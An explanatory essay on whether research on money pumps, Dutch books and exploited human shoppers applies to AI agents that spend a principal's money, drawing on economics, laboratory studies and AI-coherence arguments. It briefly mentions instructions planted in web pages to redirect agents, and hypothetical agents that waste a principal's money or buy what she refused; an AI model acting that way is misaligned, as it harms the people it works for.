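# Whether evidence on exploited human choosers transfers to deployed AI agents

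## How inconsistent choices can be exploited, and when that creates pressure to change

A person's choices are incoherent when no single set of preferences and beliefs could produce all of them, as when someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. Philosophers and economists have studied such patterns for about a century, partly because anyone who notices one can in principle take money from the chooser through a series of trades, each of which the chooser gladly accepts. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed this out in the 1920s. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether this risk proves the choices irrational, while economists have asked how often people really lose money this way and whether the losses make them more consistent.

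The question of whether inconsistent choices can be exploited now applies to deployed AI agents, which choose, buy, bargain or trade for someone outside the laboratory. They spend the money of a principal, the person or firm they act for. The counterparty in each trade may be a shop or another AI agent. Most of what economists know about exploited choosers comes from humans. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that this is a thin base, since theories of how economic agents should organize themselves all rest on one observed kind of agent. They are writing about institutions such as auctions and contracts, but their concern readily extends to exploitation.

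### Preference, transitivity and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales defines preferring X to Y behaviourally, as being disposed to choose X when both are on offer. The behavioural definition suits software better because it makes no claim about what goes on inside the system.

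Preferences are transitive when someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Cyclic preferences break this rule, and sensible people can have them. *Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes less sugar whenever the taste is the same. So she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

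An act's expected utility is the average utility of what it would lead to in each possible state of the world, weighted by the chooser's probability for that state. Utilities are numbers for how desirable the chooser finds each outcome. Bales starts from a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, which has an average value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. The theory uses utilities instead of pounds because people care about more than money. Suppose someone thinks she has a 0.2 chance of staying dry if she leaves her umbrella at home. She rates staying dry with her hands free at 10, getting wet at 0, and staying dry while carrying the umbrella at 6. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 and taking it has an expected utility of 6, so she takes it.

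Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences obey four rules will choose as if maximizing expected utility, whether or not they do this arithmetic. One of the rules is transitivity. Completeness requires the chooser to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Independence requires a chooser who prefers A to B to keep that preference when the same chance of a third outcome is added to both. Continuity requires the chooser to give up a guaranteed middling outcome for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes if the chance of the best is high enough.

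Whether someone has broken a rule depends on how one describes the options. Bales imagines a trader who starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap that for a carrot, and a third to get back to an apple. This looks like a cycle, but it fits expected utility if the trader values each item differently at different times. One can always find some such explanation, so saying only that an agent maximizes expected utility rules out no behavior. With a deployed agent, though, the principal can usually settle which description applies. If she wanted an apple and had no interest in the swaps, the agent has wasted three pennies of her money, whatever utility function fits its conduct.

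### A money pump and a Dutch book

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves the chooser with a sure loss. In the standard example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers, and she walks into a shop with stamp A.

| Swap | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
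| 1 | A | C | 10 cents |
| 2 | C | B | 20 cents |
| 3 | B | A | 30 cents |

She leaves with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less. If the dealer starts again, three more swaps cost her another 30 cents. The pump depends on two assumptions. She must be willing to pay for a stamp she prefers, and there must always be some fee she thinks worth paying, however many she has already paid. A collector who grows suspicious after one full circle and stops trading loses only 30 cents.

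Looking ahead can protect her from this scheme, but not from every scheme. If she knows which offers are coming, she can see that accepting the second swap will lead her to accept the third and finish with A, 30 cents poorer. She would rather have C and be down 10 cents, so she stops after the first swap. Gustafsson grants this, but builds other schemes that foresight doesn't block, though they require a more elaborate set of offers. In one of them, the dealer announces his whole plan at the start. She may pay 10 cents now and keep A, with no further offers. If she declines, he will offer her B for A, and if she declines that, he will offer her C for A. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between B and A less 10 cents. She prefers A to B by more than 10 cents,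 so she pays, even though she could have kept the stamp for nothing by declining every offer.

Some violations of the four rules can't be exploited with a money pump. Gustafsson finds convincing money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one against violations of continuity. A chooser who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk. This behavior is peculiar, but it doesn't guarantee that the chooser will lose out.

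A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities, much as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. It is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. Peterson (2020) gives a simple example in *Dutch Book Arguments*. A man thinks the chance of rain today is 0.5 and the chance of no rain is 0.6. He therefore considers 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. He buys both for $1.10. Exactly one of them pays, so he loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If his two probabilities had added up to less than one, the counterparty would have bought the tickets from him instead of selling them.

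The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called probabilities "incoherent" if they allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A companion theorem from 1955 shows that probabilities that obey the standard axioms don't allow one, given suitable limits on the bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence in 15 AI models by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against them, though nobody placed the bets. Coherence has little to do with accuracy, and Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

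### Losing money through incoherence and losing it in other ways

Suppose a phone customer prefers plan X to plan Y for its data, Y to Z for its price, and Z to X for its coverage. A shop assistant who has worked this out can move the customer from Z to Y, then to X, then back to Z, and collect a switching fee each time. This is exploitation through incoherence, because it relies only on the customer's circular preferences and involves no lies or concealment.

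A used-car dealer who knows that a gearbox is about to fail and keeps quiet can get a buyer to overpay even if the buyer's preferences are perfectly consistent. Exploitation by other means, as in this case, covers deceit, better information and bargaining power. Bales thinks people typically take advantage of each other in these ways in real life, and he lists fraudsters, better-informed investors and employers with economic power over their workers. For AI agents, exploitation by other means also covers planted instructions, which are text that someone hides in a web page in the hope that an agent will read it as an order.

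Philosophers separate losses caused by inconsistent preferences from losses caused by ignorance by asking what the exploiter knows. In the cases that interest the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, the bookie knows no more than the victim. Gustafsson likewise requires that the victim know the whole arrangement in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. For markets, it may be enough to use a rougher test and ask whether a coherent chooser in the same position would also have lost the money. Many actual losses will have both causes. The distinction matters because the two kinds of loss call for different responses. A buyer who unknowingly paid for a bad gearbox has reason to hire a mechanic, but no particular reason to make her preferences more consistent.

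### From a flaw to pressure

Pressure toward coherence is the tendency of losses from incoherence to make choosers more consistent or to remove them from the market. A flaw doesn't create that pressure by itself. Five things have to happen:

1. The flaw exists, so that the chooser would accept some set of trades that together lose money.
2. A counterparty finds it.
3. The counterparty can reach the chooser with the right offers, and makes a profit on them.
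4. Someone bears the loss.
5. The loss changes the chooser or drives it out.

If any step fails, the pressure disappears. The philosophical literature covers the early steps well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent bettor may never meet a clever bookie, and that constructing a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss may require knowing a very complicated logical truth that the bookie doesn't know. If a bookie takes the wrong side of the same bets, the bettor is sure to gain. Bales adds that the would-be exploiter must have both the desire and the means to exploit the flaw. For example, nobody can exploit an agent's cyclic preferences about a rare mineral without access to the mineral. He allows that ordinary events might lead an incoherent chooser through a losing sequence without an exploiter, but only the flaws those events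 happen to involve would then cause losses.

Inconsistent choosers are harder to exploit when they can refuse to trade. A competent opponent can exploit an inconsistent bettor who must post odds and accept either side of any bet. Peterson relays the objection that someone who follows the rule "never take any bets" can hold any probabilities and lose nothing. A trading program that quotes prices to anyone is fairly close to the forced bettor, while a shopping agent that is allowed to buy nothing is much less exposed.

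A trader who knows that someone's preferences are flawed may be unable to profit from the flaw, even if that person is willing to trade. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that, in their model of a competitive economy, no consumer ever makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, however odd her preferences, because rival sellers compete the gains away. A monopolist could exploit the same consumers. The theorem applies to an idealized market and leaves open how closely real markets resemble it, but it shows that incoherent choosers can survive indefinitely without anyone money-pumping them.

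The last two steps look different when an agent spends someone else's money. A person who gets money-pumped loses their own money, and may learn from it, take advice or go broke. When a deployed agent gets pumped, the principal loses the money. The agent is no poorer, and it will make the same choice next time unless a developer alters it or the principal stops using it. Who finally bears the loss may also be a legal question. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two possible approaches and find difficulties with both. One makes a registered person or firm answerable for everything an agent does, and the other gives agents their own assets, which courts could seize.

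### Where AI agents differ from people

Hadfield and Koh argue that economists can't simply relabel their models of people as models of AI agents. Four differences between people and AI agents are relevant to the chain above. The links from these differences to particular steps are mostly inferred from separate findings, since few authors have directly studied exploitation through incoherence among deployed agents.

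*Copies* are separate running instances of the same model version. Gurney and Morstatter stress that developers can copy an agent's competence exactly and cheaply, and Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents may make correlated mistakes that do not average out. Copying matters mainly for the profit step. Ten cents is not worth a week of a stamp dealer's time, but ten cents from each of a million copies is $100,000, provided the copies share the flaw. Copying can also spread the loss across a million principals, who may never notice losing ten cents each.

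*Cheap search for flaws* affects whether a counterparty finds an inconsistency to exploit. Hadfield and Koh observe that economists can run experiments on AI agents at scale and at lower cost than on human subjects. A seller with access to the same model as a buyer's agent could presumably run similar tests to find choices it can exploit.

*Repair* bears on the final step, where losses change the chooser. A developer or operator can issue a patch that changes the model or the software around it to remove a known flaw, whereas nobody can rewrite a shopper's tastes overnight. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), looking at work in which researchers built Dutch books and money pumps against language models, concludes that the inconsistencies they exploit are open to intervention. A developer who searches for flaws before release could even fix one that has never caused a loss, so market losses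 would not have prompted the repair.

AI counterparties affect both finding a flaw and profiting from it. Hadfield and Koh conjecture that AI agents could choose their moves based on each other's source code, which people can't do, and that one type of agent might come to do well by exploiting another.

Bales doubts that advanced AI will become fully immune to exploitation, mainly because he thinks the drawbacks of immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He says in a footnote that he has not explored whether AI exploiting AI would differ from people exploiting people. He suggests one reason it might: an adversary with the source code could find some forms of exploitation easier, which would make immunity more valuable. He was writing about future systems at least roughly as capable as humans, but the same question arises whenever one program can sell to another.

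## What markets have done to inconsistent people

Most shoppers sometimes make purchases that no single set of preferences could explain. Economists have estimated how much money a trader could take from them as a result, and for groceries the amount is small. It's harder to establish whether anyone takes it. Experimenters have run money pumps on volunteers in laboratories, and some sellers profit from related mistakes in ordinary markets. Laibson and Yariv's theorem about competition suggests why money pumps may be rare even if people never become consistent.

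### Grocery shoppers and an imaginary trader

Economists infer preferences from purchases. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less reveals that she prefers the first. If she later buys the second basket when the first would have cost less, her purchases conflict. A conflict can also involve three or more baskets, like the stamp collector's cycle. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such conflicts.

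Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give an example with two purchases. It is easier to follow if the goods are bread and milk:

| | Bread | Milk | She buys | She pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 loaf, 2 cartons | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 loaves, 1 carton | $5 | $4 |

Each week the shopper buys more of whatever is expensive. A trader who starts with one copy of the first basket could sell it to her for $5 in week 1 and buy the second basket for $4. In week 2 he could sell her the second basket for $5 and buy another copy of the first for $4. He would end with the same stock he started with and $2 more. The shopper could have kept that $2 by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order.

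Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this idea into a measure of how badly someone's purchases conflict. Their money pump index is the trader's profit as a share of what the shopper spent:

index = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] ÷ [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two baskets, p₁ and p₂ are the prices on the two occasions, and p₁·x₂ is what the second basket would have cost at the first prices. The bread and milk shopper scores ($1 + $1) ÷ ($5 + $5), or 20%. For a longer cycle, one compares each basket with the next in the same way, and the last with the first. One then adds the differences and divides by the total spent on those baskets.

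Echenique and colleagues applied the index to checkout records from 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They kept only food categories, combined different package sizes of the same brand, and added up purchases in four-week blocks to reduce the effect of stockpiling. Each household then had 26 baskets, which form 325 pairs, and in 395 households at least one pair conflicted. Searching for cycles of three and four baskets added one household, for a total of 396, or 80%. They did not search for longer cycles because 26 baskets can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles.

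The conflicts were mostly small. The index averaged about 6%, which Echenique and colleagues equate to $12.80 of the average $213 monthly food spending, and only a handful of households had a typical index above 10%. Conflicts were also rare. The median household with any conflicts had two conflicting pairs out of 325. The 6% is a share of spending in only the conflicting periods, so it overstates the share a household could have lost over two years. Two conflicting pairs, each covering two months of shopping, would cost about $50 out of roughly $5,500, or a little under 1%.

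Even these conflicts might not be real. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in 14% of purchases, usually because they had a coupon. A household that looks inconsistent at shelf prices could have been consistent at the prices it faced. So they estimated how large an index such errors could produce by themselves, using the spread of observed coupon discounts as the size of the error. At the 5% significance level, no household's conflicts were too large to explain this way, so they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. The test favors this result because it uses an upper bound on the effect of errors. But they had to shrink the assumed error to a fifth of its size before even 5% of the conflicts became too large to explain.

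This does not show that the shoppers were rational. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their real budgets among the goods at random, only three or four out of 494 broke the rule, so the real shoppers looked far less consistent than the random ones. The researchers see this as a problem with using random behavior as the benchmark, since it can look very close to rational. The result also suggests that a household could pass the test without being especially rational.

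Lanier and colleagues object instead that averaging over a household's conflicts can mislead. If a shopper removes a small conflict and keeps a large one, her average goes up even though she has become more consistent. They prefer to measure the most money a trader with the best plan could make from all her purchases.

Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether such traders drive inconsistent consumers out of markets. A real trader would have had to predict what a household would buy at next month's prices, stock the opposite baskets, and persuade the household to buy from him instead of the supermarket. It's hard to imagine anyone doing that for a few dollars a month. The study measures the size of the households' inconsistency, but nobody found it at the time, profited from it, or gave the households any reason to change.

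### Real money pumps in the laboratory

Experimenters have usually built their money pumps on preference reversals, which occur when people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. One gamble might offer an 81% chance of £4, and the other a 19% chance of £18. Many people prefer to play the safer gamble, yet ask for more money to part with the long shot. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the early evidence. When the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran the experiment with real payoffs in 1971, 32% of responses fit this pattern and 5% fit the opposite one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. In their experiment, people who chose the safer gamble put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time when nothing was at stake, and 70% of the time when the gambles were real.

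Anyone who answers this way can be money-pumped. Suppose she prices the long shot at £5 and the safer gamble at £3. The experimenter sells her the long shot for £5, lets her swap it for the safer gamble, which she prefers, and buys that back for £3. She ends up £2 poorer, with no gamble. In a Lichtenstein and Slovic transcript, an experimenter takes a subject through one such round, keeping 550 points and paying back 401. The subject notices what has happened, jokes about his "good reasoning", and concedes that his answers don't fit together. When the experimenter asks whether he still wants to keep them all, he says he would have to think a lot more.

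Other subjects learned quickly once the losses were real. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, forced people whose choices and prices conflicted to go through losing cycles of trades. The subjects soon stopped giving exploitable answers and applied the lesson to new pairs of gambles. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson also carried over to hypothetical gambles, including gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Their subjects became consistent mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot.

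In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) argue that these experiments mostly don't show what markets do to people. Unsurprisingly, people react to an obvious loss a few minutes after the choice that caused it. Outside the laboratory, they say, such transparent money pumps occur mainly in confidence tricks, and people probably protect themselves more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by making their preferences consistent. A subject could likewise learn to avoid the experimenter's penalty without becoming consistent in general. A later experiment that Loomes and colleagues describe is at least compatible with this. Its subjects stopped reversing their preferences even though they heard about money pumps only through hypothetical examples, and money-pumping also lowered the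 prices people put on long shots in unrelated tasks. Some of them may have learned to distrust longshots rather than to make their choices and prices agree.

Loomes and colleagues also ran a market without an arbitrageur. They put 175 students into 33 trading groups, and each group bought and sold the two gambles described above in auctions repeated six times. The middle bid or asking price set the market price. Afterwards each student chose between the gambles. The table gives the number of students whose choice conflicted with their prices.

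| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the safer gamble, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: chose the long shot, priced the safer gamble higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the safer gamble, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose the long shot, priced the safer gamble higher | 10 | 12 |

The total rose only slightly, from 59 to 61 for sellers and from 49 to 53 for buyers. Another inconsistency did fade. People usually demand more to give up a gamble than they would pay to get it, but by the sixth round this gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero among the traders who set the price. So market experience seems to correct some inconsistencies but not others.

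One reason may be that bidders in an auction lose money on only some of their mistakes. Suppose someone bids £5 for a gamble that is worth £3 to her. At a price of £6 she doesn't buy, and at £2 she gets a bargain. She loses money only when the price falls between £3 and £5, and otherwise has no reason to reconsider. Loomes and colleagues add that people may move their bids toward the last market price because they are unsure what to bid, which can look like learning. They suspect this happened in the experiment Cox and Grether (1993) report in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, where preference reversals became somewhat less common over repeated auctions.

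### Competition can stop the pump without curing the flaw

Even if markets don't reliably make people consistent, traders need not keep taking their money. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, illustrates this with apples. If you wrongly believe that an apple will save your life, you might value it at $10 million, but a competitive market will still sell you one at the price everyone else pays. If you believe that only apples from one farm will save you, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge you far more.

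He then works through a Dutch book, a term economists also use for money pumps. A consumer will receive 3 units of food today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. On any day, she gives later days half the weight she gives to the present one. So on day one she wants equal amounts on days two and three, but when day two arrives she will want twice as much that day as the next. She doesn't see this change coming. Here are her rations for the three days if she trades with a monopolist or in a competitive market:

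| | Monopolist | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist offers just enough each time to make her accept. She ends up with less food on all three days, and he keeps about a third of a unit out of six, or nearly 6%. Competing traders would undercut him until food on one day traded one for one with food on another. She would still change her mind on day two, but she would get back what she started with. If she foresaw that she would change her mind, even the monopolist could take nothing from her.

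Laibson and Yariv's theorem extends this protection to consumers whatever they believe about their own future behavior. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the assumptions the proof requires: no single trader can set prices, consumers correctly anticipate future prices, and preferences are time-separable. Time-separable means that what someone consumes at one time doesn't affect how much she values consumption at another. Food often violates this slightly, since a large lunch makes dinner less appealing.

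Without separability, a consumer can lose wealth even in a competitive market. In an example that Selden and Wei take from Laibson and Yariv, a woman cares on day one only about her consumption on day three. On day two she also cares about that day's consumption, and the richer she is, the less she leaves for day three. She knows this on day one, so her best option is to throw away some of her wealth. Selden and Wei prove that even without separability, consumers are safe if their changing tastes produce the same purchases as some fixed set of preferences would.

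Trading fees weaken the protection. In a 2004 version of their paper, Laibson and Yariv conclude that money-losing Dutch books become plausible when trading is costly, but only for people with mistaken beliefs about their own future behavior. If every trade carried a fee, the three-day consumer would pay once to even out days two and three, pay again to undo that trade, and finish with her original rations less two fees. If she expected to undo the first trade, she wouldn't make it. Adding fees to a competitive market could therefore push people toward better self-knowledge, even if their tastes kept changing.

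Competition also doesn't prevent inconsistent people from harming themselves when no one exploits them. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer begins with rations of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three days. She trades to 3, 1.5 and 1.5 on day one, and to 3, 2 and 1 on day two. The total stays at six units and no trader makes a profit. Yet by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off keeping her original rations.

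Laibson and Yariv point out that we can't tell from the absence of Dutch books alone whether consumers are consistent or competition among sellers prevents their exploitation.

### Sellers who profit from mistakes

Sellers do make money from consumers' mistakes, usually without leading them through a cycle of trades, since a single contract can be enough. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied contracts and attendance at three American health clubs, with records for 7,752 members over three years. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went to the gym 4.3 times a month on average. That came to more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They gave up about $600 in savings over their memberships. A leading explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control, much as the three-day consumer did.

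Online auctions offer a more direct test. A consistent bidder should bid a dollar less for every dollar the seller charges for shipping, so the seller gains nothing by moving part of the price into the shipping fee. Laibson reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran 80 auctions on eBay to compare shipping fees. On average, items with free shipping brought in $7.54, and items with a $3.99 shipping fee brought in $10.14, including the fee. In a later study of 76 iPod auctions, the researchers also varied where the fee appeared. When buyers saw it only at checkout, each extra dollar of shipping raised the seller's revenue by an estimated $1.13. When the fee was at the top of the auction page, each extra dollar still raised revenue by 66 cents.

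Only some of the exploitation in these auctions depends on inconsistency. A consistent bidder could overpay because they never saw a fee. But a bidder who can see the shipping fee and doesn't subtract all of it from their bid is inconsistent, because they are treating a dollar of shipping as less than a dollar. Printer ink looks more like a case of poor information. Laibson priced an HP printer at $29.99 and calculated that printing 500 pages a month for four years would cost another $2,400. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the cost of ink per page when they bought the printer.

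Laibson and the economist Xavier Gabaix built a model in which an honest competitor can't win these customers by telling them what they are paying. Suppose a bank account costs $50 a year to provide, and half of a bank's customers pay $40 in fees that they didn't expect. Competition drives the upfront price down to $30, because the fees bring in an average of $20 per customer. The unwary customers pay $70. Customers who know about the fees can avoid them with $10 worth of effort, so the account costs them $40. Now a rival opens with no hidden fees, charges $50, and explains to everyone how the other bank makes its money. The rival gains no business, because customers who listen are better off staying where they are and avoiding the fees.

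In this model no bank makes a profit overall, so competition has had part of the effect one would expect from Laibson and Yariv's theorem. But the unwary customers still lose, and their losses pay for the careful customers' cheap accounts. The banks also have no reason to teach the unwary customers better habits. Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar's study of American credit card offers suggests that some sellers target the customers most likely to make such mistakes. Card issuers sent less educated customers offers with lower introductory rates and much higher fees for paying late or going over the limit.

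### Whether losing traders disappear

Even if losses taught inconsistent traders nothing, markets might still get rid of them by making them poor. For example, Ann and Bob bet every day on a fair coin, each dividing all their wealth between heads and tails according to the probabilities they believe. Ann thinks heads has a 50% chance, and Bob thinks it has a 70% chance. Whatever the market price of the bets, Bob's wealth relative to Ann's grows by a factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 when the coin lands heads and shrinks by a factor of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 when it lands tails. After one head and one tail, it has fallen to 0.84 of its starting value. After ten of each, it is down to about 0.17, even if nobody knows that Bob is wrong or tries to exploit him.

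The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved that if traders are equally patient and can bet on everything that might happen, those with accurate beliefs eventually end up with nearly all the wealth, given some technical conditions. If traders can't bet on everything, those with worse beliefs may survive. Bradford De Long and his co-authors showed that traders can also benefit from underestimating how much an asset's price will swing, because they buy more of it than they otherwise would. If the market pays people for bearing that risk, these traders can earn higher average returns than more accurate ones, and in some cases end up with most of the wealth.

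These results bear on incoherence only indirectly. Bob's probabilities add up to one, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him. He loses because he is wrong about the coin. Traders with inconsistent beliefs will often be wrong too, and will lose money the same way if they bet. But losses drive people out of a market slowly if they have other income; a household that loses 1% of its grocery budget, for example, will keep buying groceries.

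### What the human results depend on

The human evidence suggests that inconsistent people lose modest amounts and learn unevenly, and there is little sign that they leave the market. This may be because pressure toward coherence is always weak, or because of four features of human consumers and their markets, none of which has to hold when the chooser is an AI agent.

- People's flaws vary, and other people can't easily see them. Echenique and colleagues found no systematic pattern in when the grocery conflicts occurred, so a trader would have needed a separate plan for each household. The gym, the auction sellers and the banks had an easier task, because they profited from a mistake that many customers made in the same way. They didn't need to know anything about an individual's other choices. This suggests that it matters a great deal whether a flaw is shared, perhaps more than how large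 it is.

- People learn slowly, and mostly from losses they notice. The laboratory subjects improved within minutes because the experimenter took their money in front of them. The auction students had six rounds of feedback on each gamble, and their preference reversals persisted. Gym members paid too much for months. Slow learning limits how far losses make people consistent, but it also gives sellers time to build a business around a mistake.

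- Those who choose usually bear the loss. The subject who gives up 149 points is the one who has to decide whether to change his answers. The survival results need this too, since they work by making the losing trader poorer. Human agents such as fund managers already strain this condition, though their clients can fire them.

- Sellers compete, and the customer can reach more than one of them. This is what protects the three-day consumer, who is just as inconsistent with one trader as with many. Where there is only one seller, where fees make it costly to trade, or where customers overlook part of the price, the protection is weaker or fails entirely.

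## The case that AI agents face stronger pressure

The best-known argument that AI will become hard to exploit predates today's shopping agents and concerns much more capable systems. According to this argument, those systems, or the people building them, are likely to remove flaws before anyone profits from them. People can rarely do this for themselves, so the modest losses and uneven learning of human consumers may be a poor guide to what happens with AI.

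### Removing flaws before anyone exploits them

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to improve themselves and would approximate rational economic agents, almost whatever their goals. He gave a short version in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Omohundro thought markets push agents toward rational behavior because other people have a reason to look for inconsistent preferences and take money from whoever has them, much as competition between species pushes toward rational behavior in evolution.

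He also thought that force was limited, because competitors only put pressure on the flaws they are currently exploiting. In his view, this is why humans behave sensibly in situations our ancestors often faced and make systematic mistakes in new ones. It would also explain why the grocery shoppers stayed inconsistent, since nobody was exploiting them. But a self-improving AI would look for all its own vulnerabilities and remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix. Shopping agents don't normally redesign themselves between purchases, so the developer would have to look for their vulnerabilities.

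Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument on the website Arbital. The Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes an agent that will pay $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to get back to Berkeley. Its programmers don't need to know any theorems to object, because they can see that they have spent $150 on going nowhere. Yudkowsky also expects training to remove such behavior, because a system that avoids obvious waste will usually do better at whatever its developers reward.

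An agent can waste money like this without circular preferences. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and an orange, having lost three apples by trading at inconsistent rates. A purchasing agent might similarly pay $8 to get one order a day early but refuse to pay $3 to do the same for another. If the principal cares equally about the two orders, speeding up the second order instead would have given her the same benefit for $5 less.

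Other flaws are harder to spot. Most people say they prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin flip might cancel the game. Yudkowsky turns this pattern into a money pump with a switch that starts on the certain million. Before the coin flip, the chooser pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the flip doesn't cancel the game, she pays another penny to move it back.

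Yudkowsky expects that people won't be able to predict any large, specific inconsistency in a highly optimized system. If we could work out the flaw easily, the system could have easily found and removed it too. He doesn't expect perfect coherence, because it would take too much computation. For example, a system might give a theorem a low probability, then think of a lemma that helps to prove it and give the theorem and lemma together a higher probability.

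He allows that some flaws may be too harmless to be worth fixing, and that the process that produces a system may overlook a particular kind of flaw. The second exception seems more serious for deployed agents. A developer who trains a shopping agent only on ordinary shops could miss a flaw that costs nothing until the agent meets a seller who is looking for it.

### A force of unknown strength

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argues more modestly that coherence makes some behavior more likely. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had argued that we can infer little about an AI's behavior from its coherence, because any behavior, even twitching on the ground, maximizes some utility function. Grace agrees that coherence doesn't rule out any behavior, but she thinks an agent whose actual preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if an observer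 could invent a preference that would explain everything it does.

Grace's example is an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The principal now pays $6 for less than she could have had for $5. If the assistant aims to get her a good membership and save her money, it has failed by its own standards. Grace adds that the agent's makers and users have much the same reason to fix the problem, if they can.

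She describes three ways incoherence could lead to change: the agent could reform its own preferences, its makers could design or select more coherent agents, or coherent agents could outcompete the rest. The second way also covers agents that are internally consistent but have different preferences from their principals. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your agent then buys you one for $15 because it's Tuesday. The agent may in fact value red balls more on Tuesdays, but the two of you together could have done better.

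Stronger pressure does not guarantee that an agent will become coherent. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists four conditions for change. The agent must be able to detect the flaw, the likely loss must be large enough to make the flaw a priority, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Similar conditions would apply to a developer who controls the agent. Grace concludes that some pressure toward coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

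She notes that humans have stayed incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. She is wary of drawing conclusions about AI from this, because the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is to reform, which may be very different for a machine. Developers of deployed agents seem to meet at least two of her conditions better than human shoppers do, since they can test a model's choices systematically and then change the model.

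### The effort that goes into building AI

Bales reconstructs the argument around optimization power, his term for the work and resources that go into making a system capable. People work hard to improve AI systems, keeping and funding the most capable ones and dropping the others. They will probably also use AI to improve AI, for example to generate training data. If exploitable systems are less competent, all this effort should make systems less exploitable, even if nobody is thinking about coherence. Bales prefers this version to the older idea that AI systems will rewrite themselves, because he isn't sure they would.

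He doubts that AI will become immune to exploitation, but he accepts that development effort will probably make it harder to exploit. He expects this pressure to be strongest in situations that a system is likely to encounter and where exploitation is a serious risk. A shopping agent deals with sellers every day, so its purchases seem an obvious place for such effort.

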